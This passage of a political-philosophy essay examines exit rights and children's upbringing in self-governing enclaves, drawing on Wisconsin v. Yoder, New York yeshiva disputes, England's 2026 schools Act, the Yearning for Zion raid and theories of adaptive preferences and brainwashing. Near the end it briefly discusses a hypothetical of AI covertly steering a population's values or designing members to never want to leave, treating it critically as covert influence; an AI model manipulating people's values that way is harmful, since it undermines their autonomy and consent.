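In the late 1960s Wisconsin required children to stay in school until they were 16. Three fathers in Green County, two of them Old Order Amish and one a member of a related Mennonite church, stopped sending their children to school after eighth grade. Two of the children, Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, were 15, and the third, Vernon Yutzy, was 14. Before the trial the fathers' lawyer proposed a compromise that Pennsylvania already used, under which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent refused, and the county court fined each father $5.

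In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of religion prevented Wisconsin from forcing the Amish parents in the case to send their children to high school. Expert witnesses had testified, without contradiction, that high school would take the children away just when they needed to learn Amish work and prepare for baptism, and that it might eventually destroy the community. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, weighed this against the one or two more years of school that Wisconsin wanted for children who were already learning a trade at home. Burger thought that few other groups could make such a case. He relied on three centuries of Amish history, and he excluded people who reject modern life for philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond. Most enclaves in an archipelago would be new, and many would be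 secular, so they could not rely on his reasoning.

Wisconsin also argued that some children would leave the Amish and need the schooling. Burger called this "highly speculative" and found no specific evidence in the record that the Amish were losing members. This is the weakest part of the opinion. Justice Byron White, who voted with him, cited testimony about members leaving, and Justice William Douglas cited a loss of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. Greksa and Korbin's later figures from Geauga showed heavy losses in the older generations too. Burger also expected employers to want people with Amish work habits. That may well be true of farm and factory jobs, but White pointed out that some children might wish to be nuclear physicists or ballet dancers.

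White voted for the parents because eight years of school had already given the children basic literacy. He wrote that the case would be very different if a religion forbade school altogether. Ruth's enclave, where schooling stops at age eleven, falls between the two.

Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school, so he agreed that her father should win. Barbara and Vernon had not testified, and he would have sent their fathers' cases back for new hearings. A child who wanted to be a pianist or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition, he wrote, and the decision would affect the child's whole life. He didn't think consulting children would be difficult, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256 Amish children of school age in Wisconsin. Burger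 answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, that the children were not parties to the case, and that nothing suggested they disagreed with their parents. He left open what should happen if a child did want to go to high school.

In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) treats the case as a test of Feinberg's right and as an example of what happens to a 15-year-old who is denied a say in her education. Barbara may have been glad to leave school, but the record doesn't show whether she was, which was Douglas's complaint.

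Douglas was right that a court should hear the child, but a hearing can't replace an education. Frieda testified at her father's trial, where few teenagers would have felt free to contradict him. Someone who has never attended high school also has little idea of what she would be giving up.

### Yeshivas and home education in 2026

New York has been having a similar dispute over yeshivas (Jewish religious schools), particularly Hasidic ones. A state law more than 130 years old requires private schools to provide an education "substantially equivalent" to that in public schools. According to JNS's *NYC must say publicly how it decides if yeshivahs are complying*, the state concluded in 2023, after an eight-year investigation, that 18 of 27 Hasidic schools taught too little English, mathematics, science and social studies.

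Since then the state has lost most of its power to intervene. In May 2025 it enacted a law that lets schools design their own exams and choose their own accreditors, and postpones the compliance deadline by more than seven years, so a boy who was six at the time will be at least thirteen when it arrives. In June 2025 the state's highest court ruled that the existing regulations neither oblige parents to take a child out of an inadequate school nor allow officials to close it. Yeshiva World News' *Legal Showdown*, which openly sides with the yeshivas, quotes that ruling and a later one from a court in Albany, which let schools that had already failed count as compliant as soon as they chose one of the new forms of assessment. Michael Rebell, a professor at Columbia University, has sued to strike down the 2025 law, and in early 2026 two organisations representing yeshivas asked the court to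 dismiss his case.

Defenders of the yeshivas point to exam results. The Jewish Press (2026) reports that in data it obtained in 2018, yeshivas had 19 of the 20 best private-school scores on the state's English exam. The newspaper acknowledges that schools which give the exam may not resemble the rest. A school that teaches hardly any English is unlikely to enter its pupils, so these results don't rebut the findings about the 18 schools. The newspaper's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because schools can hardly meet a standard that officials haven't disclosed. It asked New York City in January 2020 for records of how officials interpret the law, including the Amish ruling, but an appeals court didn't order the city to release them until 12 November 2026.

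England has concentrated on finding out where the children are. Previously, as Christian Today's *Controversial home education regulations come into effect* explains, parents who had never enrolled a child in school didn't have to tell anyone. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the Department for Education's *Families to save up to £1,000 as children’s reforms become law* (2026) promises that registers will make every child "visible to local authorities". Whittaker, in *Children’s wellbeing and schools act*, lists the main powers:

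- Councils must keep a register of children who are not in school, and may ask to visit a registered child at home.
- Parents need the council's permission to withdraw a child from a special school, or any child who is the subject of a child protection plan or enquiry. The council must refuse if it thinks school would be in the child's best interests.
- The government may define "full-time" education, which determines whether a place counts as an independent school and so has to register, accept inspection and meet standards.
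- Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, may enter premises where it suspects that somebody is running an illegal school.

Much of this still depended on further regulations when Whittaker wrote in May 2026, and home educators were still waiting for the details in July. Some intend to challenge the Act. In *England's New Homeschool Law Looks All Too Familiar*, written for an American home-schooling campaign, Dentel (2026) says the Act requires parents to obtain approval and reflects a mistrust of them. By Whittaker's account, only parents in the second group need permission. The Christian Institute, a British campaign group, objects more narrowly that the council now decides what is best for some children, many of whom are disabled.

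Officials in New York know where the pupils are but can do little when a school fails them. English councils will also know where children are, but they can learn less about what a contented family teaches at home. An overarching authority would need a register of children, and it could test them instead of approving their schools. Ruth might sit short tests in reading and arithmetic at nine and thirteen, in a language used outside the community. Her parents could teach her however they liked. If she failed, the authority would send a tutor, and it would penalize her parents only if they refused to let the tutor in.

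Burger's opinion mentions that Thomas Jefferson disliked forcing instruction on a child against a parent's will, and instead suggested making citizenship depend on being able to read "in some tongue, native or acquired". This would punish Ruth for what her parents failed to do. A child could also meet the requirement in a language that nobody speaks outside the enclave.

One could avoid these fights by leaving children's education alone and helping people once they are adults, but some skills are much harder to learn after childhood. In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) argues that a bare right to leave is little more than lip service, but that teaching children to be autonomous intrudes too far into their communities. She would have the wider society build "entrance paths" for adults who leave, as it does for immigrants, through help with work, leisure and civic life. Hanna,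 who is already 19, needs this help. But Yehuda Moses, the former Haredi bookkeeper, never made up enough of his schooling to finish a degree. With good help for adults, the authority could ask less of schools, but it would still have to insist on the basics.

### A class about everywhere else

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* proposes two protections for children. UniGov enforces "some pretty strict laws on child-rearing", which Alexander does not describe. It also sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities, give them a basic view of the world, and explain how to find the nearest official who can arrange for them to leave. The list of communities starts with UniGov's capital and ends with the offer of a ship to found a new community. Alexander concedes that this solution is not perfect.

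Whoever writes the class has considerable power. Alexander wants it to be "non-brainwashed", but a Hutterite and an atheist will disagree about what that means, and a government that lists its own capital first has an interest in the result. The authority could reduce the problem by teaching mainly facts that people can check: that Ruth may leave, at what age, whom to ask, what a room costs and which places take newcomers. Each enclave could write its own page, and the authority would correct only false statements of fact. The teachers could include people who are glad they left an enclave and people who left and went back.

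Even so, some parents will object more to this class than to extra mathematics. The Amish accepted elementary school because they thought it exposed their children to few worldly values, but a class about other ways of life is meant to expose children to such values. The authority can't remove this burden on parents' consciences, so it should keep the class short. But it can't drop the class, because children who have never heard of the open city can't use their right to go there.

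Parents may also undo the lesson at home. An hour a week for forty weeks a year, from age seven to sixteen, comes to 360 hours, less than 1% of the about 46,000 hours a child is awake in those years. The class can't outweigh the influence of home, but it doesn't need to. If Ruth's father tells her that the teacher is godless and that city people are miserable, he is passing on his opinions, as any parent may. He goes too far if he beats her for attending or tells her that the authority puts runaways in prison. She most needs to remember an address and the face of someone she has met several times, and her father's scorn can't easily make her forget them.

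### The Yearning for Zion raid

A raid in Texas shows how badly enforcing strict child-rearing laws can go. The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints is a polygamous sect whose leader, Warren Jeffs, had a compound there called the Yearning for Zion ranch. In late March 2008, a caller told a helpline that she was sixteen and that her husband at the ranch was abusing her. Officials raided the ranch in early April but never found her, and the calls were apparently a hoax. Ben-Porath, who calls the operation a "crude intervention", counts 439 children and young women removed after allegations of forced underage marriage, child abuse and rape. Some of the women said they did not want to go.

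In May an appeals court in Austin ruled that the state had not justified the removals, and the Texas Supreme Court agreed a week later. Texas law allowed an emergency removal only if a child faced urgent danger. The child protection department had some evidence about teenage girls. For the boys and the youngest children, it relied largely on the argument that the sect's beliefs would eventually turn girls into victims and boys into abusers. The appeals court did not accept that as proof of immediate danger. Three of the nine Supreme Court justices would have let the state keep custody of the girls who had reached puberty. The children began returning home in early June, after about two months.

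Neither court measured how those two months affected the children. The rulings establish only that the state separated hundreds of them from their parents without showing that each was in danger, which is reason enough not to do it again. Such removals probably also discourage reporting, because a girl who knows that one telephone call could send her baby brother to strangers has a strong reason not to make it.

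Leaving the ranch alone would have been wrong too. The department later concluded that men had married twelve girls aged 12 to 15, and in 2011 a Texas jury convicted Jeffs of sexually assaulting two girls, one of them 12. The Texas Supreme Court noted that judges already had milder powers, such as ordering a suspected abuser out of the home or forbidding anyone to take a child out of the area. An authority that investigated each household separately could have protected those girls and left the toddlers with their mothers. Alexander's remedy for coercion, burning the city, has the same fault as the raid on a far larger scale, since most people in any city are not the culprits and many are children.

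The same sect harmed boys in a different way. Because some men had several wives, it had too many young men, and Ben-Porath reports that Jeffs sent some of them away while others left by choice. Many of these "lost boys" were unemployed and abused drugs or alcohol. A right to leave doesn't help a fifteen-year-old boy whose elders have expelled him. The authority should therefore forbid enclaves to expel minors. If a family refuses to keep a child, the enclave should pay for the child's care elsewhere until adulthood.

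### At what age may a child leave alone?

Alexander sets no minimum age. The daughter in his story walks into an embassy and is in another community the next day. That might suit a girl of seventeen, but it would also let a nine-year-old leave to live among strangers after a quarrel with her mother. If the authority made everyone wait until eighteen, it would fail a girl whose parents had arranged for her to marry at fifteen. Many people who leave ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel do so before they are adults.

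Douglas cited psychologists who thought that a 14-year-old's moral and intellectual maturity comes close to an adult's. Later research has largely supported this for calm decisions, but much less for decisions that teenagers make in anger or in front of friends. Children's present wishes also deserve some weight before they are fully autonomous, as Millum argues in discussing a child of atheists who wants to go to church. The authority could therefore separate asking for help from leaving for good:

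| Age | Ask for help and stay somewhere safe for a few days | Leave for good |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Yes | Only if a judge finds serious danger at home |
| 12 to 15 | Yes | After a hearing at which her own advocate speaks for her |
| 16 or over | Yes | Whenever she decides |

The exact ages are arbitrary, and some children will always be a month too young. That matters less under the protections in the first column, because a child of any age could leave home immediately, and nobody could hold a wedding while she was away. The authority would have to find her a guardian as well as a ticket. Even well-meant care can separate siblings. In England, the Children's Commissioner's *The Children's Wellbeing and School Act passes into law* reports that 32% of children in care who have a sibling live apart from them, and that children see staying in touch as fundamental to feeling safe.

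### Who speaks for the child?

Burger let the parents speak for their children, and Wisconsin argued its case without considering what the children wanted. An independent advocate would speak for the children themselves. The Children's Commissioner does this in part for England's children as a group. She says she has heard from a million of them. She welcomed the 2026 Act but warned that some children are "seen but never truly helped". A public official who can criticise the government in this way is useful, but Ruth would also need her own advocate.

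Ruth's advocate should not answer to the enclave, which wants to keep her, or to the officials who decide on removals, who may want to justify a decision they have already made. He would meet her privately from time to time and tell a judge what she wants, even when he thinks she is mistaken. Somebody else should argue about what is good for her. Otherwise the judge will hear only the opinions of two adults.

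### Medicine and the body

Burger accepted that the state may limit parents' power where their decisions endanger a child's health or safety. Whether parents may make a particular medical choice depends partly on whether the child could undo it later and whether it can safely wait until she is old enough to make it herself.

A vaccination often can't wait, because the disease may come first. Feldman (2021), in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, uses Feinberg's theory to suggest that children may have a right to vaccination, and asks whether American states violate it when they let parents refuse for non-medical reasons. A blood transfusion after an accident is an even clearer case, since a child who dies has no future to keep open. Female genital cutting can always wait, and it does serious and permanent harm. An authority should forbid it whatever the parents believe,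 although it could occur in Kukathas's order.

Circumcising boys is a harder case. *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) asks whether Feinberg's principle applies to circumcision without a medical reason. The operation is permanent and a boy could choose it as an adult, which favours waiting. But Jewish parents believe they must circumcise a son on the eighth day, so for them waiting means breaking a commandment. A circumcised man can also leave his community as easily as anyone else, so the need to protect exit doesn't settle the matter. Anyone who wants a ban has to argue from the boy's present right over his own body, and show that the injury is serious enough to justify banning a practice central to two religions.

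### Custody when one parent leaves

Suppose Hanna marries after all, has two children and decides at 26 to leave. If the enclave's court decides who keeps the children, its judges will probably regard her leaving as a sin and the children as members. She will then stay, as many mothers would, whatever leaving payment she is offered. But if the parent who leaves could always take the children, their father might lose them overnight although he had done nothing wrong.

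Most countries, though not the United States, have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes. This doesn't decide Hanna's case, because she and her husband sincerely disagree about what is best. He believes the children should grow up in the faith, and she believes her daughter should stay at school past eleven. Judges also tend to value stability, which favours the parent who stays in the house, near the children's grandparents and friends.

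A promise between parents can make this worse, as it did in the New York case *Weisberger v. Weisberger*. A Hasidic couple agreed when they divorced to give their children a Hasidic upbringing. The mother later stopped living by Hasidic rules, and a trial judge gave the father custody. In 2017 an appeals court reversed the decision, partly because the judge had given the agreement too much weight. The same principle should apply in an archipelago. Parents can make promises to each other about a child's religion, but the child is not a party to them, and a charter that assigns all children to the enclave should have no force in a custody case.

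A neutral tribunal should hear such cases, with judges from outside the enclave and an advocate for the children. It should not hold leaving or staying against a parent, and it should consider religious practices only where they do a child definite harm or good. Schooling would then favour Hanna, and the children's closeness to their father and grandparents would favour him.

The weeks before the hearing may matter as much as the judgment. Under the Hague Convention of 1980, a country normally returns a child whom one parent has wrongfully taken abroad, so that courts in the child's home country can decide custody. This is a sensible way to discourage abduction among states with fair courts, but among enclaves it would return Hanna's children to the judges she was trying to avoid. The authority could instead let the parent who has done most of the caring take the children to a safe place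 near the border, require weekly visits with the other parent, and hold the hearing within a month or two.

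## What if a community raises members never to want to leave?

Suppose Hanna has a cousin, Esther, who is 38. The overarching authority has given Esther's enclave everything a member needs to leave, including an open city to go to, a leaving payment and a private hour with an official every year. Each year the official asks Esther whether she would like to leave, and she says that she is content. She may well be right about her own life. But the enclave has spent 38 years teaching her to give that answer, and these protections don't help someone who has been taught not to want to leave.

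An adaptive preference is one that a person has formed by fitting her wishes to the few options she has. Philosophers disagree about which preferences belong under this heading, and the disagreement shows up in the details of Esther's life:

- As a girl she longed to be a nurse. The elders told her that girls could not train, and she was miserable for a year. Then she decided that nursing was dirty work that hardens a woman, and she still thinks so.
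- She left school at eleven, reads slowly and has never wished to read better.
- She eats last, after her husband and sons, and is often faint. There is plenty of food, but she thinks this is how a mother should behave.
- She covers her hair, as every woman in the enclave does, and loves the custom.

### Elster's fox

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster uses the fable to criticize the form of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Leaders make the same mistake when they defend the ban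 on nurses by pointing out that Esther despises nursing.

Elster's definition is narrow. The fox first wanted the grapes, and then his wish changed through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Elster excludes character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He also excludes learning by experience and desires that somebody else induces by manipulation. Esther's contempt for nursing fits his definition, but her lack of interest in reading does not, because she never wanted to read better. A community that sets out to raise contented members is manipulating them, which Elster treats as a separate problem.

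Elster also suggests that necessity has not shaped a person's want if she is free both to do the thing and not to do it. Enclave leaders could cite this in their defence, since Esther is free to leave and wants to stay. But the argument works only if she was free to leave, and knew it, when she formed that wish. If the embassy opened when she was 36, she had already wanted to stay for decades.

### Nussbaum's list

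In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum objects that "sour grapes", or giving up a desire because it is out of reach, is often harmless. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to fly like birds or play professional basketball. Most of them adjust their hopes to what they can do, and are probably better off. Elster was more concerned with cases such as feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that we need a theory of what people have a right to in order to explain why their adjustment is bad and hers is not.

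Her own theory lists central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be. They include being healthy, being safe from violence, having an education, taking part in politics and owning property on the same terms as men. In her view, when a society chooses its basic principles, it should disregard people's habitual preferences for going without any of these.

This account covers people who never wanted what they lack. Nussbaum takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, researchers near Calcutta asked widowed people about their health. 45.6% of the widowers called it "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally worse fed and less healthy. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently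 felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them about health and hygiene. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum wants people to have these capabilities without being forced to use them. Esther can leave her books unread for the rest of her life, but the enclave cannot use her indifference to justify ending her daughters' schooling at eleven.

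### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is mainly about poor women in the global South. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition, under which a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing (a minimally good human life), the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe that people might give it up if they examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader does not require the process to be unconscious or the person to be irrational. She deliberately leaves her idea of flourishing vague so that outsiders have to fill it in together with the people concerned.

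She also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume a woman likes her situation when she is only making the best of it. They overlook trade-offs, as when a woman accepts the risk of HIV because she could lose her income and safety if she refused her husband. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. An official who disapproved of Esther's headscarf would probably be making the third mistake. If food were short and Esther ate last so that her sons could eat, an official who wanted to talk to her about self-respect would be overlooking a trade-off, because what the family would need is more food.

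| What Esther prefers | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
| She despises nursing, which she once longed to do | Adaptive | No excuse for barring women from training | Probably not adaptive, since she can live well without nursing |
| She has never wanted to read better | Not adaptive | No excuse for denying girls an education | Adaptive only if poor reading seriously harms her life and she might come to want more |
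| She eats last, with plenty of food, and is often faint | Not adaptive, unless she once wanted more | No excuse for leaving her badly fed | Adaptive, if she might change her mind |
| She loves covering her hair | Not adaptive | No objection, if women may choose | Not adaptive |

Elster cares about how a wish arose, Nussbaum about what the person lacks, and Khader about whether the wish harms her and could change. None of them would call Esther's wish to stay an adaptive preference just because the enclave is strict. Nussbaum's approach is the most practical for an authority writing general rules, because the authority can require schools for girls without judging anyone's state of mind. Khader's is more useful to the official who meets with Esther once a year.

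### Who decides that a wish doesn't count?

Once an official has decided that the enclave conditioned Esther, he can explain away anything she tells him, taking complaints as evidence that the enclave is oppressive and a lack of complaints as evidence that it conditioned her thoroughly. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), an article on disability, discusses the worry that dismissing someone's strongly held preferences amounts to calling her irrational. When disabled people say they are happy, others often assume that they have merely got used to their condition. Ordinary people seem ready to make such judgements. The survey *Adaptive Preferences* asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence, and they often ascribed adaptive attitudes to her. The survey doesn't show whether they were right.

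Nussbaum knows that feminists like her are accused of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas. She answers that people remain free not to use a capability, and that she revises her list of capabilities in light of what people want once they are informed and unafraid. She had given property rights little prominence, partly because she associated them with American libertarians, but moved them up the list after women in India told her how much it mattered to them to own land in their own names. She also points out that oppressed people themselves say that oppression can shape their desires. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, said that Indians under British rule had developed the mentality of a good country-house servant. This is a strong example, but Nehru was including himself in the criticism, and an official who says the same of Esther needs much more evidence.

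Khader replies that such women are not generally passive or confused, and that they fail to want what is good for them only in some respects. Esther may accept eating last but still fight her husband for a week to get her daughter a doctor. An official can start from what she already fights for, and Khader would have him work out with her what should change. This answers the charge of disrespect as long as Esther wants a minimally good life. Khader admits that some people do not, and that they are difficult cases for her approach.

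The philosopher Harriet Baber explains such behaviour as a rational choice among poor options, according to *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women*. If that is true of Esther, she would act differently once she had better options, without anyone having to change her wishes. The review of Khader's book raises a similar doubt. If a woman is choosing sensibly in a bad situation, nothing is wrong with her preferences, so it is unclear why anyone should call them adaptive.

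A critic could also object that Nussbaum's rule is one-sided. She discounts a habitual preference for going without education but counts an equally habitual preference for having it. Yet a professor's daughter has hardly chosen her love of books more freely than Esther chose her indifference. Nussbaum accepts this asymmetry because she relies on her list, not on a theory of how people form free preferences. Her position is honest, but someone who rejects the list has no reason to change their mind on learning that Esther's preference is adaptive.

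An authority over many kinds of community should therefore keep its list short and use the label only to offer people more. It may teach, provide food, and come back next year to ask again. It should not take Esther out of the enclave, or overrule her refusal, because an official thinks her contentment is not really hers. This leaves some injustice alone. A short list might do nothing about the wages of Jayamma, an Indian brickworker Nussbaum describes, who earned less than men for heavier work and didn't protest because that was how things were.

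### Upbringing, isolation, fear and deception

All parents shape what their children want, and it can't be wrong merely to succeed. A secular couple who read to their daughter every night hope she will love books, and Esther's mother sang hymns with her for much the same reason.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, calls an influence covert if it could no longer explain a person's wish once she knew about it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream in the interval and suppose that they simply like it. If they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reason for wanting it or regard the wish as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Colburn argues that covert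 influence undermines autonomy because the person is no longer deciding for herself what is valuable.

Esther's mother could tell her, "You love these hymns because we sang them together", and Esther would go on loving them. But if an elder told her that city hospitals let believers die, and then admitted he had made this up to keep her at home, he couldn't expect it to keep working. Colburn's line therefore rules out deception but allows most ordinary upbringing.

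Isolation is harder to judge. It makes lies last longer because nobody is there to contradict them. But parents can be open about it, for example by explaining that they have no television because they want their children to love a quiet life. The judgment then depends on how complete the isolation is and whether a child who asks about the outside world can get a true answer from someone.

Fear can also be open. A girl may know that her father will beat her if she asks about the city, so she stops asking, and ten years later she may have stopped wondering. An authority can forbid threats that people are able to carry out, such as a beating or the loss of one's children. It can't forbid warnings of hell in the same way, because parents who believe in hell are warning their daughter of a danger they think is real, and no official can rule on whether it exists. An official can make sure that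 she meets people who left and are not afraid, but some children who are sincerely taught to fear damnation will still find it harder to leave than if the gate were locked.

### The dispute over brainwashing

In 1950 Edward Hunter, a CIA agent working under cover as a journalist, coined the word "brainwashing" for methods the Chinese communists supposedly used. The scholars Robert Jay Lifton and Edgar Schein later studied people the Chinese had held. They believed they had found some evidence of unusual techniques, which Lifton called "thought reform" and Schein called "coercive persuasion". Even when captors had complete physical control, such methods rarely produced lasting converts. Of the several thousand American prisoners who survived captivity in the Korean War, 21 refused to go home.

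The later argument about religious groups dates to the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Langone (2005) in *Academic Disputes and Dialogue Collection*. In 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the Guyana settlement of an American movement called Peoples Temple. Around the same time, some parents had their grown children "deprogrammed" to get them out of sects. Some deprogrammers showed the danger of calling someone's wishes inauthentic when they kidnapped adults and held them until they gave up their beliefs, on the theory that these adults had no will of their own to respect.

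Introvigne (2022), in *Brainwashing*, reports that most academics and courts have long rejected theories of brainwashing. *The Brainwashing Myth* (The Conversation, 2018) also rejects the idea, and its author had two sisters among the people who planned the Jonestown deaths. But some scholars, lawyers and former members find the concept useful. *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* (2008) notes that accused groups want to discredit it to protect their public image, and that scholars on both sides have reputations at stake. Comparing the number of people on each side is therefore not a good way to settle the matter.

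Part of the dispute over brainwashing is about what the word means. Lindquist and Kent (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, find that the main exchanges between sociologists and their critics left it unclear whether brainwashing was a psychological condition or a social programme. This matters because a group can run a programme meant to break down its members' independence without achieving it. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended workshops that the Unification Church (the "Moonies") held near London in 1979. Roughly nine in ten never joined, and most of those who did had left within two years. Her findings are strong evidence against any irresistible technique, but they don't show how the pressure affected the few who stayed.

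Researchers have recently borrowed the idea of "coercive control" from work on domestic violence, where it describes how an abuser dominates a partner through isolation, surveillance and threats. *"Cults," Coercion, and Control* objects that some commentators use this language to revive old rhetoric about brainwashing. That may be true, but the newer idea has an advantage for officials, because they don't need a theory of what happened to a woman's mind to establish that somebody cut off her telephone or threatened her sister.

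Very little of this research is about people like Esther, who was never recruited. Anthony and Robbins (2004) observe in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* that a disproportionate amount of the work on these movements has focused on whether recruitment was involuntary. An adult who resists a weekend of pressure can fall back on earlier beliefs and friends, which a child born in the enclave doesn't have. The research supports the claim that people comply when others isolate and frighten them, but whether any method takes away the ability to choose remains in dispute. Studies of converts can't settle how far a whole childhood could take away that ability.

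### Testing a contented member

An official who wants to know whether Esther's contentment is her own could start by showing her other ways of living. It matters whom she sees living them. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor from Ahmedabad whom Nussbaum quotes, made videos with a group of self-employed women. She said that poor women who saw others like themselves working as health workers felt they could learn to do it too. Esther would probably learn more from a former member with four children than from a film about the city. If she is unmoved, she may be content, or she may have been told for so long that the city is wicked that she sees only wickedness in it. If she changes her mind, the elders will say that the official put the new wish into her head. He can answer them only if he told her the truth and left her free to ignore it.

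Esther's first month outside would be the hardest, because she would have no friends and would miss her children, so her return might show only that moving is hard. A longer stay creates the opposite problem. Elster pointed out that people can come to prefer wherever they live, whether city or country. If Esther is happy in the city after five years, she may have discovered what she wanted, or she may have adapted a second time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses that people also tend to value a thing more once they own it, and something similar may be true of a way of life.

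The official could instead tell Esther how she came by her wishes and ask whether she minds. Colburn does not require people to have already reflected in this way. It is enough that she would approve of her values if she thought about them, which is fair to devout people who have never seen a reason to. But he also discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that shows how the test can fail. A wife wants to be obedient, and she also wants to have no disobedient wishes. If her upbringing gave her both wants, it will also lead her to approve of her obedience. The most thoroughly conditioned members would therefore pass the test most easily. An official can learn more when a member fails it. If Esther is furious to discover that the elder invented his story about hospitals, her fear of the city was never really her own.

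Incoherent preferences may be another sign to look for. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that people who deliberately reshape their characters end up with preferences that fit together, while sour grapes leave a person's preferences incoherent. If Esther despises nursing but begs the midwife for stories about difficult births, some of her old wish may have survived. This is a hint at most, since many people have incoherent preferences for innocent reasons.

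The most promising test is to ask people who have lived both lives. Nussbaum, following John Stuart Mill, finds that women who have learned to read, or to stand up to a violent husband, usually do not want to go back. She grants that some women return to veiling or to life at home, but denies that they usually want to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted having given up the veil, yet she strongly opposed a campaign to make every woman wear one. An official could similarly ask Esther whether a girl who longs to be a nurse today should be able to train. If Esther says yes, she accepts her own life but does not want the rule that led to it.

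This test has its own gaps. Most people who have lived both lives wanted to leave, and they may differ from those who never did. Someone who has lost her faith can no longer experience prayer as a believer does. And not everyone changes in the expected direction. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after receiving small loans meant to free them. Khader could reply that money alone doesn't improve conditions, particularly if a husband becomes more violent when his wife earns more. That is often true, but if a theorist says it of every woman who doesn't change, her theory can't be refuted. Nussbaum runs a similar risk when she says that Iranian women who campaigned for religious restrictions did not foresee how repressive the regime would be.

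These tests are better suited to judging a community's methods than a member's contentment. If most members who learn the truth about hospitals are angry, the authority has good reason to act against the lie. It can do so without deciding whether Esther's contentment is false, which an official couldn't say with confidence even after using all the tests together.

### Members designed to stay

All these tests assume that some part of a person escapes her community's influence. Nussbaum thinks some part always does. She quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who said that nobody can argue a hungry person out of being hungry. In her view, the desires for food, movement, security, health and the use of one's reason are fairly permanent, and a culture can blunt but not remove them.

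Under the heading "AI-Enabled Mind-Design", Ramsahoye suggests that states could eventually "manufacture members whose values are aligned by construction" and who would therefore have no desire to leave. He gives this idea one sentence and describes no method, so it is best read as a limiting case rather than a forecast. He also describes a less extreme possibility, in which AI gradually steers a population's values while people experience the change as voluntary. That would be covert influence in Colburn's sense, and anyone who objects to the cinema's hidden frames should object to it too.

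Suppose a state of two million people designs its children to love it, and is completely honest about it. It teaches them about every other community and offers them tickets, money and a month outside. They all come home. When officials explain to them how the state made them, the children say they know and are glad.

These people pass every test. They have no sour grapes, because they never wanted anything else, and they are not under covert influence, because they know how they came to be as they are. (Colburn says only that a person's commitments must be free of covert influence to be independent, and leaves open whether that is enough.) Khader's definition counts a preference as adaptive only if we believe the person might be persuaded to change it, so the more thoroughly the state shapes people, the harder it becomes to call their preferences adaptive. Nussbaum agrees with Sen that lacking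 a basic capability matters in itself, whether or not the person minds. Her list of capabilities includes the ability to think critically about how to live, and a person who cannot consider leaving lacks part of it. But she also supports her list by pointing to the delight of women who gain new capabilities, and she concedes that this appeal would be in serious trouble if people's desires were adaptive through and through, as they would be here.

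The right to leave still protects members in whom the design fails, even if the other members will never want to use it. If the design failed in one child in a thousand, 2,000 people in this state could come to want to leave, probably with nobody around them who understood why. An authority that closed the embassy because hardly anyone used it would trap them.

For everybody else, the right to leave comes too late. Leaders who have manufactured their members' approval cannot use it as evidence that the rules are acceptable, just as someone who forges signatures on a petition cannot cite them as support. The leaders may reply that these members are happy and would not otherwise have existed, so nobody is worse off. Philosophers have found that argument hard to answer, but the objection to manufactured approval doesn't depend on anyone being worse off. The objection concerns whether the community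 has earned its exemption from the limits that bind an ordinary state.

The authority would therefore need to regulate how members are made as well as how they leave, by forbidding anyone to alter a child so that she cannot come to want another life. Ramsahoye's own standard of free exit and entry would not be enough. He would allow non-violent intervention against a regime that locks its members in, but this state could let its members leave freely. The rule need not condemn ordinary parents who hope that their children will stay. Some Amish and ultra-Orthodox children leave despite their upbringing, and a right to leave is useful only while parents and leaders can fail to make people want to stay.

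## What do dissenters need who want to stay?

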